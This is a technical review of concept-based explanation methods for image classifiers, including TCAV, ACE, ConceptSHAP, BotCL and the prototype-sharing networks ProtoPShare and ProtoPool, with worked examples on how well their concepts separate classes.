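A concept's vector can also encode other concepts, which *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls entanglement. In its example, a "striped" vector also encodes red, so the TCAV score for stripes includes the effect of red. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) attributes entanglement to fitting each vector independently, which lets correlations in the data make the vectors for different concepts similar.

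Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, demonstrated the error by training a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar didn't change the prediction, but the TCAV score for colour was still 1.0. When each class had equal numbers of red and green bars, TCAV correctly found no effect of colour.

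The problem also occurs with photographs. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures that never contained an artificial mark, the outline of a microscope lens, so the network couldn't have learned to rely on it. They then tested the classifier on pictures where they had added the mark, mostly to melanomas. As the correlation between mark and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that a linear separator assigned to the mark rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts and classes. This can happen because a separator can predict the mark from the diagnosis.

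Their own method, ICON, analyzes all the concepts and classes together. It divides the variation in a layer's activations among them and assigns any shared part to the one that contributes most. In the last two layers, it attributed less than 1% of the variation to the mark. In a simulation with known answers, ICON also had a smaller error than the seven comparison methods in both internal layers tested.

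Such a correction needs pictures in which the concept and the class vary at least partly independently, but a class-concept table gives every picture of a class the same concept label. In the animal table, a picture is labeled "stripes" exactly when it is labeled "zebra" or "tiger". The concept label therefore adds no information to the class labels, and no statistical method can separate the concept from the classes using these labels alone.

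### Checking with a new class or within one class

A researcher can test whether a vector detects stripes, rather than the particular classes that have them, by holding out a striped class. The researcher fits the vector without any tiger pictures, then checks whether tigers score higher than unstriped animals. If they do, the reason can't be that the vector learned "zebra or tiger", since the fitting involved no tigers.

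This idea comes from zero-shot recognition, in which a program recognises classes without training pictures of them. *Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014) explains that this is possible because classes share attributes, so a program can learn an attribute from some classes and detect it in others. An exclusive concept can't be checked this way because no other class has it.

The result depends on which classes remain. If zebras are the only striped animals left, the difference of means (leaving white fur aside) is 1 for stripes, 0.67 for hooves and 0.33 for mane. A tiger scores 1 for its stripes and a horse scores 1 for its hooves and mane, so the check fails even though the layer has a perfect stripes unit. Fitting the vector on several striped classes that have little else in common would reduce this problem. Passing isn't conclusive either, because tigers might score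 high for their white fur. A striped class without white fur, such as wasps, would be a stronger test.

Another check compares pictures with and without the concept from a single class, so that features every member of the class has cancel out of the difference of means. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a known case of a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. To find a vector for the tag, a researcher could compare horse pictures with and without it.

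This is harder for concepts that belong to the animal. Comparing pictures of male lions and lionesses would give a vector for manes, but the two also differ in build. Practically no zebras lack stripes. Even where suitable pictures exist, they may be scarce. In the data that Delzer and Bender studied, so few pictures went against the usual pairing of class and misleading feature that choosing and tuning methods to correct the classifier became unreliable.

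Researchers can also alter the pictures. Goyal and colleagues define a concept's causal effect as the average change in the classifier's output when the concept is added and everything else stays the same. They could change the colour of the bars directly. For photographs, they propose a program that generates versions with and without the concept. But the program learns from the same data as the classifier, so if bicycles and cars often appear together in that data, it might add cars whenever it adds bicycles.

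For a texture like stripes, it may be easiest to use pictures of things outside the classes, such as shirts, fences and wallpaper, but no such pictures can substitute for those of a hooked beak.

A bad vector can also cause errors when developers use it to change a network. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) describes a network that had learned to rely on a green box added to pictures of artificial birds. The vector for the box also responded to pictures of one class without the box, so removing the vector's direction from the activations pushed some of those pictures towards the wrong answer.

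### Finding a description for a neuron

Concept induction starts with a single neuron and looks for a description of the pictures that activate it, whereas concept vectors start with a concept and look for a direction in the activations. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) applied concept induction to a late layer of 64 neurons in a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, bedroom and street.

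For each neuron, the positive examples were pictures that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples were pictures that activated it to at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in each picture. A program linked these objects to a hierarchy of about two million categories derived from Wikipedia, then searched for descriptions that fit the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. It ranked the descriptions by coverage, the share of all examples that a description sorts correctly.

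For one neuron, the best description was "cross walk", with a coverage of 99.4%. To test this label, Dalal and colleagues downloaded new pictures from Google Images. The neuron responded to 88.7% of the crosswalk pictures and 28.9% of the pictures for other labels. They accepted a label if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron, then used further pictures to test whether activations were significantly higher for that label than for others.

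The new pictures were essential because a program with millions of categories to choose from can often find one that fits the original examples by chance. For another neuron, the label "paper towels and jar" had a coverage of 99.9%, but none of the new pictures for that label activated the neuron.

Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two other ways of naming neurons. CLIP-Dissect used CLIP to choose names from 20,000 common English words, and the language model GPT-4 named neurons from lists of the objects in the positive and negative pictures. After removing repeated labels, Dalal and colleagues report 19 validated labels for concept induction, 12 for GPT-4 and 5 for CLIP-Dissect, though "skyscraper" still appears twice in the concept induction list. GPT-4, which often gave several neurons the same label, had the most validated neurons, with 25 compared with 19 for concept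 induction and 8 for CLIP-Dissect.

When concept vectors were fitted for all the candidate labels, validated or not, their average accuracy on new pictures was 91.5% for the 69 concepts from concept induction, 91.6% for the 22 from CLIP-Dissect and 87.6% for the 21 from GPT-4. Keeping only the 22 most accurate concepts from concept induction raises its average to 96.0%, but comparing that figure with the other methods' averages is unfair because their concepts weren't selected in the same way.

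Several of GPT-4's validated labels, including "bedroom", "kitchen" and "bathroom", are names of the network's own classes. The neurons with these labels may detect a class instead of a concept that several classes share. Concept induction's labels mostly name objects, but a neuron with an object label could still detect a class. For example, a neuron labelled "shower stall and cistern" could equally be a bathroom detector. Testing this would require pictures of bathrooms without those objects.

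The validated labels also vary in how well a neuron's response predicts what a picture shows. The neuron for "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway, responded to 95.5% of the pictures for its label but also to 85.0% of the others. If one picture in ten shows a central reservation, only about 11% of the pictures that the neuron responds to will show one. For the crosswalk neuron, the same calculation gives about 25%.

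## Concepts taken from one class or from all classes (ACE and ConceptSHAP)

Testing a network for named concepts can't reveal one that nobody thought to name, such as the players' jerseys that a network may use to recognise basketballs. In 2019, two groups published methods that find concepts in a trained network without starting from a list. ACE (automated concept-based explanation) takes concepts from the pictures of one class at a time. ConceptSHAP learns one set of concepts for all the classes, so it can show which classes share a concept.

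### Cutting up the pictures of one class

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, applied ACE to 100 randomly chosen classes of Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier. For each class, ACE takes 50 training pictures and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which gives 145 segments per picture and 7,250 per class. The large segments tend to capture whole objects, the medium ones parts of objects, and the small ones textures and colours.

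The program enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture, fills the space around it with grey, and records the network's activations in a late layer. It then groups segments with similar activations into 25 clusters and keeps the 40 segments closest to the centre of each, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 remain. It also drops clusters whose segments come from only a few pictures. Asphalt, which appears in almost every picture of a police van, forms a cluster that counts as a concept of the class, but grass that appears in a single picture does not.

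Each remaining cluster is a concept. The program computes a concept vector from the cluster's segments and ranks the concepts by TCAV score. This score is the share of the class's pictures for which a small step along the vector raises the class's logit. For police vans, the lettering ranked high but the asphalt did not. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked first, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48.

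### Testing the concepts on people and on the network

About 30 people looked at sets of six images and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. In a second test, participants saw four segments of the same concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful group. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time, but agreed less on what to call it. When they described it in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

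To test whether the network depends on the concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues added and removed them in 1,000 new pictures, starting with the most important. Adding the top five concepts restored about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had got right. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much of each picture the five concepts cover, since the largest segments can contain most of an animal. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, therefore plot accuracy against the share of pixels removed. They point out that a "concept" covering the whole object would do best on such a test without explaining anything.

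Ghorbani and colleagues also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. For more than half of the classes, it classified more than 40% correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Four concepts can therefore be enough to identify a class even when the segments don't form a recognisable animal. But the test doesn't show which of the four mattered, or whether three of them would have fit another class equally well.

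ACE uses the network to determine which segments are alike, and this doesn't always work. When *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) applied it to networks trained on CIFAR-10, the segments within a concept showed "almost no consistency". Vielhaben and colleagues also object to enlarging the segments, because this can distort their proportions and makes them unlike anything the network saw in training. Enlarging also removes information about size, so a small patch of fur and a large one can look the same.

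### Why ACE can't show what distinguishes a class

ACE forms a class's concepts from pictures of that class alone. If it is run on zebras and then on tigers, it may find stripes both times, but as two clusters, each with its own vector. To fill in a class-concept table, someone has to decide whether the two clusters are the same concept. That can be difficult even within one class. ACE once returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't say whether the network treats them differently or ACE should have merged them.

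The TCAV score doesn't provide the missing comparison, because it uses only one class's logit. Suppose a small step towards stripes raises the zebra logit by 0.1 and the tiger logit by 0.2 in every zebra picture. The TCAV score for zebras is 1, the highest possible, even though the step makes tiger more likely relative to zebra. Jerseys may have a similar problem, since volleyball and rugby players wear them too. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) similarly points out that a concept's importance for "beagle" doesn't show whether the concept helps to tell beagles from English foxhounds.

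Running ACE on every class and comparing the clusters afterwards might reveal some shared concepts, but it would miss any that the filter removed from one of the classes. If grass appeared in 30 of 50 rabbit pictures and 3 of 50 fox pictures, only the rabbit would get a grass concept. The table would then show grass as exclusive to rabbits, with a 0 for foxes, even though a few fox pictures contained it.

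### Learning one set of concepts for all classes

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, start instead by asking how fully the concepts capture what the network uses to classify pictures. Ten concepts can each have a high TCAV score and still leave most of the network's decisions unexplained.

Their program learns a chosen number of concept vectors from pictures of all the classes. It divides each picture into patches and scores every patch on every concept, setting low scores to zero. A small added network then approximates the layer's activations from these scores alone, and the rest of the original classifier, which stays unchanged, predicts the class from the result. Training adjusts the vectors and the small network to make this prediction as accurate as possible. Two more terms in the objective keep the concepts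 understandable by drawing each vector close to the patches that match it best and pushing different vectors apart.

The completeness score measures how much accuracy survives. If the original network's accuracy is A, the best accuracy from concept scores alone is a, and the accuracy of guessing is r, then

completeness = (a − r) / (A − r).

A score of 1 means that the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

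Completeness is simple to interpret in the five-animal table from the first section if every detector is perfect, every picture shows exactly the concepts in its class's row, and the original network makes no errors. With equal numbers of pictures per class, r is 20%. If several animals have the same row, the program can do no better than always name the same one for their pictures.

| Concepts kept | Animals with the same row | Best accuracy | Completeness |
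|---|---|---|---|
| None | All five | 20% | 0 |
| Any one | Two in one group, three in the other | 40% | 0.25 |
| Hooves, mane | Zebra and horse; tiger and cougar | 60% | 0.50 |
| Stripes, hooves | Lion and cougar | 80% | 0.75 |
| Stripes, mane | Horse and lion | 80% | 0.75 |
| All three | None | 100% | 1 |

Here completeness is 1 exactly when every class has a unique signature. This doesn't hold for a real network, because the program keeps a graded score for each concept in each patch instead of one yes or no for each concept in the whole picture. With 49 patches and 53 concepts, for example, it would have 2,597 scores. These can show where a concept appears, how strongly, and next to what, so they may separate two classes that have the same concepts. High completeness is therefore weaker evidence of unique signatures than the animal example suggests.

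### Dividing completeness among the concepts

ConceptSHAP divides the completeness score among the concepts using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it. Imagine adding the concepts one at a time and noting how much each raises completeness. The gain depends on which concepts came before, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. For m concepts, the value of concept i is

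sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)],

where η is completeness and the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts.

Three concepts can be added in six orders. In the animal table, stripes add 0.25 if they come first and 0.5 if they come second or third, which averages to 0.42. Hooves add 0.5 when the order is stripes, hooves, mane, and 0.25 in the other five, which averages to 0.29. The mane also gets 0.29, since it adds 0.5 only when the order is stripes, mane, hooves. The three values add up to the total completeness of 1. A tail, which all five animals have, would get 0 because adding it never separates any of them.

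Stripes get the highest value even though two classes share them, so they don't identify either one. Each of the three concepts splits the animals into a group of two and a group of three, so the concepts are equally useful on their own. Stripes are worth more in combination because they separate the zebra from the horse and the tiger from the cougar, which hooves and mane don't. TCAV has no comparable way to measure the contribution of a partially shared concept.

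Yeh and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that checks whether a picture contains an odd or even number of concepts. If there are ten concepts, knowing nine of them is no better than knowing none, so the nine have a completeness of 0. TCAV scores could miss all ten, because adding a concept raises or lowers the logit depending on which others are present.

Yeh and colleagues also define a version of ConceptSHAP for individual classes, which measures accuracy only on that class's pictures. It can show, for example, how much a concept helps the network distinguish zebras from all the other classes together, but not which of those classes the concept rules out.

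### A test with known shapes

To check whether the program finds the right concepts, Yeh and colleagues made pictures containing up to 15 different coloured shapes, each present with a probability of one half. The network had to predict 15 yes/no labels that depended on only five of the shapes. For example, one label was "yes" if exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. Several labels depended on each of the five shapes, so these shapes were shared concepts by design.

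Five methods each returned five concepts. For each method, eight graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning looked at the ten patches closest to each concept and named the shape the patches had in common.

| Method | Relevant shapes identified, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's discovery method | 5.0 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.9 |
| k-means clustering of patches | 3.8 |
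| ACE with patches | 3.0 |
| ACE with segments | 2.8 |

The other methods sometimes found the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept or returned a shape that had no effect on the labels. An objective that rewards completeness discourages duplicates and irrelevant shapes because neither improves the prediction. But the test favours such an objective because the labels followed exact rules and five concepts were enough to predict them all, which may not be true of photographs.

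### Grass as a concept of squirrels and rabbits

Yeh and colleagues then used Animals with Attributes, which has 26,905 training pictures of 50 kinds of animal, and an Inception-V3 network that classified 90% of the test pictures correctly. They asked for 70 concepts and removed one of each pair whose vectors were nearly identical, which left 53. Completeness stayed above 0.9 over a wide range of settings. If guessing is right 2% of the time, a completeness of 0.9 means that about 81% of the pictures can be classified correctly from the concept scores alone.

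Many of the concepts mattered for several classes. An oval head with large round black eyes was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. The front of a cat-like face was important for bobcats, lions, leopards and tigers, but also for antelopes and gorillas. Grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which Yeh and colleagues attribute to all three animals appearing in prairie. They also list concepts for sky or ocean, sandy ground, and a grey surface like an asphalt road.

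They named these concepts by looking at the closest patches and did not repeat the user study on animals. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) criticise this in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. "Grass" is a safe name for a patch of green texture, but the concept named as a cat-like face, which gorillas share, may be something harder to describe.

Whether grass should count as a concept of the rabbit class depends on what the table is for. According to *Multi-task CNN Model for Attribute Prediction* (2016), the human-made table for Animals with Attributes has entries for habitat as well as colours and body parts. By that standard, living in fields is as much a property of rabbits as long ears. But a detector of green texture responds to where the photograph was taken, not where the animal lives, so it assigns the concept to a walrus on a lawn but not to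 a rabbit in a kitchen.

The grass concept is still useful for prediction as long as new pictures come from the same kinds of places. It helps to distinguish rabbits from whales, but some of the other 50 concepts have to distinguish rabbits from squirrels, which share both the grass and the round-eyed head. If the backgrounds change, a signature that includes grass becomes wrong for all three grassland animals. Koh and colleagues credited shared concepts with protecting their bird models when the backgrounds changed, but each species in that test had its own background. A shared concept offers no such protection when the concept is itself the background.

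ConceptSHAP shows that the network's accuracy depends on the grass, but it doesn't show whether this dependence is a mistake. Researchers could measure the harm it does by pasting rabbits onto sand or carpet and checking how often the network still recognises them.

### Learning the concepts together with the classifier

*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced BotCL (bottleneck concept learner), which learns its concepts while it learns to classify, whereas ACE and ConceptSHAP explain an existing network. BotCL is a concept bottleneck model that needs no concept labels. For each concept, it computes a map of where the concept appears in the image and turns the map into a score between 0 and 1. A final layer multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up to get each class's logit. A positive weight means the concept tends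 to occur with the class.

Unlike ACE, BotCL compares classes during training. It takes pairs of pictures and subtracts the number of concepts on which they differ from the number on which they agree. It then rewards a high score if the pictures belong to the same class and a low score if they don't. Suppose two birds of different species agree on 12 of 20 concepts and differ on 8. The score is 4 and the penalty is log(1 + e⁴), or about 4.0. If they agreed on 8 and differed on 12, the penalty would be about 0.02. Training therefore pushes the classes' rows apart, much as an error-correcting code separates its codewords, while other loss terms encourage each concept to look consistent across pictures.

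With 50 concepts, BotCL classified 74.0% of the CUB test pictures correctly, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary network of the same kind. On the first 200 ImageNet classes, the figures were 79.5% and 78.6%. With more classes, BotCL was less accurate than the ordinary network, and training tended to fail when Wang and colleagues used too many concepts. The extra comparison between pictures helped a lot on CUB, where a version trained instead to redraw each picture from its concept scores reached only 69.3%.

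A single concept can separate two classes, such as the handwritten digits 0 and 9. They shared three of the five concepts that BotCL detected most often and differed only in one, the lower end of the vertical stroke in a 9. When Wang and colleagues removed that concept and had the redrawing version of BotCL reconstruct a 9, the result looked like a 0.

A model trained on 50 bird species had a concept for feet, which most species share. Wang and colleagues took a picture of a yellow-headed blackbird and found the eight pictures with the most similar concept scores. More black-headed birds appeared among the eight when they switched off the concept for the yellow head, but the eight pictures stayed the same when they switched off the one for feet. They conclude that some concepts don't contribute to classification.

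That conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't measure accuracy. Switching off the feet lowers the blackbird's similarity to every picture with feet by the same amount, so the order of those pictures can't change. Any concept that nearly all the birds have would give this result. Feet may even be useful in the final layer, which has no constant term, because a concept that is almost always present can replace that term by adding a fixed amount to each class's logit. The feet would then affect the predictions without providing any information about the species.

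People found BotCL's bird concepts almost as recognisable as concepts marked by hand. Thirty participants per concept chose phrases to describe the highlighted regions, or answered that they saw nothing consistent. They found something consistent in 87% of cases, compared with 95% for regions that Wang and colleagues had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. But comparing classes doesn't guarantee that each concept is a single feature. In a version of the test with coloured shapes, one BotCL concept often covered several shapes.

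### HU-MCD

Recent methods have improved the segments and the names more than the comparison between classes. Grobrügge and colleagues' HU-MCD follows ACE's general procedure but replaces the rough segments with those of the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline objects and their parts. It also makes the classifier ignore everything outside the segment at each layer, so the surrounding area doesn't have to be filled with grey.

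In a study of HU-MCD, 41 participants saw a picture with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, the method of Vielhaben and colleagues. This task is harder than ACE's original tests because the wrong answers are also real concepts. It tests whether people can distinguish the concepts within a class, but not whether those concepts distinguish one class from another.

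HU-MCD takes its completeness score from MCD, which defines completeness differently from Yeh and colleagues. In the network's last layer, a class's logit is a weighted sum of the activations. Each concept covers one or more directions in the space of activations, and completeness is the share of the class's squared weights that lies within the directions the concepts together cover. It measures how much of one class's logit the concepts explain, so it can be high for concepts that don't separate the class from others.

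For example, suppose a layer has two units and a stripes concept covers the first. The zebra's weights are (3, 1) and the tiger's are (3, −1). The concept accounts for 9/10 of the squared weight for each class, a completeness of 0.9. But the first unit raises both logits equally, so only the second unit, which the concept doesn't cover, affects the choice between zebra and tiger.

HU-MCD can use pictures of one class or of the whole training set. Grobrügge and colleagues tested it on ten ImageNet classes, with 400 pictures each, and presented the concepts class by class. The classes, such as zebra, airliner and golden retriever, mostly look very different, and the researchers leave closely related classes for future work. One concept they found for the tailed frog was a human hand, which, like the jerseys, appears in the photographs but is not a feature of the class itself.

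### ConEx

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) names concepts before looking for them in images. For each class, a language model lists visible features, such as "red shoulder patches", "black plumage" and "black beak" for the red-winged blackbird. Another program then looks for each feature in the pictures of that class and outlines it. ConEx keeps a feature if it appears in at least 15% of the pictures and passes a test of how well the outlined regions match the object. This left 348 concepts for CUB and 3,602 for ImageNet. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) also names the concepts it discovers and presents them class by class.

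The language model is supposed to choose features that distinguish the class, but ConEx doesn't check this against pictures of other classes. "Black beak" can pass even if half the species in the dataset have one. A feature can also pass without being visible in most pictures of its own class. The CUB concepts appeared in 39% of their class's pictures on average, so treating them as a signature would give many pictures the wrong row.

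Other classes do affect the concept vectors. ConEx computes each vector as the difference between the mean of 100 segments showing the concept and the mean of 100 showing other concepts. If the other segments include tiger stripes, the vector for zebra stripes will emphasise how the two differ, such as in colour. Elisha and colleagues report better vectors when they exclude segments that resemble the concept. Excluding tiger stripes would bring the vector closer to stripes in general, which may make it better for detecting the shared concept but worse for telling the two animals apart.

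In a study with 58 participants and nearly the same design as Grobrügge and colleagues', people matched 72% of the highlighted regions to the right concept for ConEx and 58% for ACE. ACE scored 43% in the earlier study, so we can't tell from the two studies whether ConEx or HU-MCD is easier to understand. ConEx is less likely to reveal that a network relies on jerseys, hands or grass, because the language model lists features of the object itself and the filter favours regions that cover that object.

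Elisha and colleagues did run one test that compares classes, using FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with five parts each. The test selects two classes, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. The explanation for each class should give more weight to the parts that class shares with the bird. ConEx scored 0.92 out of 1, and the best of the other methods scored 0.88. But for this test, Elisha and colleagues gave ConEx the five parts as its concepts, so it didn't have to discover which features the classes shared.

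## Image parts shared between bird species (ProtoPShare and ProtoPool)

When ACE finds stripes in both zebras and tigers, a person has to decide whether they are the same concept. ProtoPShare and ProtoPool automate this decision. Both are classifiers that recognise a bird or a car by comparing parts of the picture with stored example parts, called prototypes.

### Adding up similarities to stored patches

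Both methods build on ProtoPNet, which appeared in 2019. ProtoPNet divides a picture into a grid of patches, typically 7 by 7, and computes a list of activations for each patch. A prototype is a list of the same length, and its score for the picture depends on the patch that matches it best:

g = max log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

Here d is the distance between a patch's activations and the prototype, the maximum runs over all patches, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score is about 1.6 if the closest patch has d² = 0.25, and about 0.2 if it has d² = 4. To get a class's logit, the network multiplies each prototype's score by a weight for that class and adds up the results.

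Late in training, the program replaces each prototype with the activations of the nearest patch from the training pictures of its class, so every prototype corresponds to an actual piece of a photograph. A person can then check a prediction by comparing patches of the new picture with the training patches they supposedly resemble.

Each class has its own prototypes, usually ten, which makes 2,000 for the 200 bird species in CUB and 1,960 for the 196 car models in Stanford Cars. In a class-concept table, every prototype would count as an exclusive concept, even if it shows a part that many species have. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow, which have separate prototypes for the same kind of eye. Training pushes each prototype away from pictures of other classes, so the two eye prototypes can end up far apart in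 activation space.

ProtoPNet's developers suggested deleting prototypes whose nearest patches come from several classes, because these usually show background. Rymarczyk and colleagues found that about 30% of the deleted prototypes showed real parts of the bird or car. Deleting prototypes this way therefore removes concepts that only some classes share, along with the background.

### Merging prototypes with similar scores (ProtoPShare)

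ProtoPShare starts with a trained ProtoPNet and merges the most similar prototypes in steps, for example 5% at a time. For each pair, it deletes one prototype, makes that prototype's class use the other, and adds the deleted prototype's weights to the other's. It then briefly retrains the last layer.

Distance is a poor guide to which prototypes to merge, since training may have pushed copies of the same part apart. ProtoPShare instead compares the scores of two prototypes, p and q, on every training picture x:

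similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σₓ (g(x, p) − g(x, q))².

Suppose one sparrow's eye prototype scores 3.0, 0.5 and 2.0 on three pictures, and the other sparrow's eye prototype scores 2.8, 0.6 and 2.1. The squared differences add up to 0.06, so the similarity is about 17. A wing prototype that scores 1.0, 2.5 and 2.0 has a similarity of only about 0.13 with the first eye prototype.

In a study, 57 people compared a pair of prototypes chosen by this formula with a pair chosen by distance, and said which pair was more consistent. They chose the formula's pair in 195 of 285 answers and the distance-based pair in 61, and couldn't decide in 29. In one case, the program merged 18 prototypes from 17 classes into one prototype for a belly brighter than the wings.

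The formula uses only the highest score in each picture, not the position of the patch that produced it. If the same species have both a yellow throat and a yellow belly, prototypes for the two parts may score alike on every picture, and the program may merge them. Concept vectors have a similar problem when a concept coincides with a group of classes.

Rymarczyk and colleagues also prove that merging can't change a correct prediction if the right class is far enough ahead. Under their assumptions, each merged prototype changes a class's logit by at most 0.7 to 0.8. One of those assumptions is that the merged prototypes are close together in activation space, so the proof doesn't cover the distant pairs that the method is meant to find.

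### Choosing prototypes from a common pool (ProtoPool)

ProtoPShare needs a full set of separate prototypes before it can merge any. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProtoPool, which learns the prototypes and their assignment to classes together. Its pool has 202 prototypes for the birds and 195 for the cars. Each class has ten slots, and each slot has a probability for every prototype in the pool. A slot's probabilities are about equal at the start of training, and by the end one of them should be close to 1.

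A technique called Gumbel-Softmax makes this possible. If a slot has learned the value qᵢ for prototype i, its probability is

yᵢ = exp((qᵢ + ηᵢ)/τ) / Σₘ exp((qₘ + ηₘ)/τ),

where the η are random numbers and τ is a setting that the program lowers during training. The randomness lets a slot try different prototypes early on. With the randomness left out, two prototypes with values 2 and 1 get probabilities of 73% and 27% at τ = 1, but the first gets more than 99.99% at τ = 0.1. A penalty discourages a class from putting the same prototype in two slots.

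On cars, replacing Gumbel-Softmax with an ordinary softmax reduced accuracy from 88.9% to 64.5%, and also removing the penalty reduced it to 30.8%.

ProtoPNet's score can be high when every patch resembles the prototype, as with a plain blue sky. ProtoPool also changes this score, by subtracting the average over all patches from the maximum. Rymarczyk and colleagues call the result focal similarity. A sky prototype that scores 3 on all 49 patches has a focal similarity of 0, while a beak prototype that scores 3 on one patch and 0.2 on the other 48 has a focal similarity of about 2.7.

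Focal similarity hardly affected accuracy, but 40 participants gave the highlighted features an average salience rating of 3.66 out of 5 with it and 2.85 without it. A salient feature can still be part of the background, because a single twig also matches only a few patches.

### Accuracy before and after sharing

The table gives the results Rymarczyk and colleagues reported in 2021 for versions built on the same network, ResNet-34. TesNet is another method with separate prototypes for each class, which it keeps perpendicular to one another.

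| Method | Shares prototypes | Bird prototypes | Bird accuracy | Car prototypes | Car accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | No | 1,655 | 79.5% | 1,960 | 86.1% |
| TesNet | No | 2,000 | 82.7% | 1,960 | 92.6% |
| ProtoPShare | Yes | 400 | 74.7% | 480 | 86.4% |
| ProtoPool | Yes | 202 | 80.3% | 195 | 89.3% |

Merging prototypes lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on birds but not on cars. It still gave higher accuracy than starting with few prototypes. A ProtoPNet trained with 400 bird prototypes, two per species, reached 72.6%, and a network that shared 400 prototypes among all species from the start reached 68.3%.

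ProtoPool matched ProtoPNet's accuracy with about an eighth as many bird prototypes, but not with every underlying network. With DenseNet-121, it reached 73.6% accuracy on birds, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet. TesNet's results show that sharing isn't necessary for high accuracy. The main gain from sharing is a shorter list of parts. Enlarging ProtoPool's pool beyond about 200 prototypes didn't help.

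### How many classes share a prototype

Rymarczyk and colleagues trained ProtoPool on cars five times and plotted how many classes shared each prototype. They say most prototypes were shared by five classes and some by more than thirty, but they also give an average of 2.73 classes per prototype.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If more than half of the prototypes belong to five classes each, the average is above 2.5 even if the rest belong to none, and above 3 if the rest belong to one each. The number of slots suggests a much higher average, because filling ten slots for each of 196 classes takes 1,960 assignments, or about ten classes for each of the 195 prototypes. An average of 2.73 would mean that each class uses fewer than three different prototypes on average. A distribution that peaks at five and extends beyond thirty could easily average ten, so the plot fits the method's design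 better than the stated average does. Rymarczyk and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 2.73, which may be an average of something else.

Similar classes share more prototypes than they would if each prototype belonged to ten classes chosen at random, in which case two or three prototypes would usually be enough to identify a car. In ProtoPShare, the Audi S5 Coupe shares four prototypes with the Audi S5 Convertible and none with the Acura RL Sedan. Lincoln's sparrow shares three with the Savannah sparrow and none with the prairie warbler. The classes hardest to tell apart therefore depend most on the prototypes they don't share. ProtoPool gives the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler four common prototypes for yellow feathers, and separates them by prototypes for heads and wing feathers.

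The distribution of sharing was almost the same in all five runs, but different assignments of parts to cars can produce the same distribution, so the same cars may not have shared the same parts each time. Rymarczyk and colleagues report that the runs found similar relations between classes, but they illustrate this with only five of the 196 car models.

### What people see in the prototypes

For a shared prototype to be a concept, it should match the same feature in every class that uses it. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) tested several methods with online participants, using images of birds, cars and seven ImageNet classes of cats, dogs and their relatives.

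| Share of cases | ProtoPNet | TesNet | ProtoPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prototype shows a relevant part | 65.5% | 95.2% | 61.1% |
| The prototype and the matched region look alike | 40.4% | 43.0% | 31.7% |
| People guess the network's decision correctly | 96.0% | 92.9% | 48.8% |

The second row is the most relevant to shared meaning. People saw a likeness in less than a third of ProtoPool's matches, although methods without sharing did only somewhat better. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of open problems, includes an example from ProtoTree, which arranges shared prototypes in a decision tree. The network gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to patches that a person may see as unrelated.

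Participants in the guessing task saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes and the numbers of the classes they belonged to. Davoodi and colleagues attribute ProtoPool's low result to its prototypes belonging to several classes. When each prototype belonged to only one class, participants could mostly pick the class number that appeared most often. For ProtoPool, they saw only three classes per prototype, although each bird prototype would belong to about ten if every slot were filled. The display may therefore have left out the class that the prototypes had in common.

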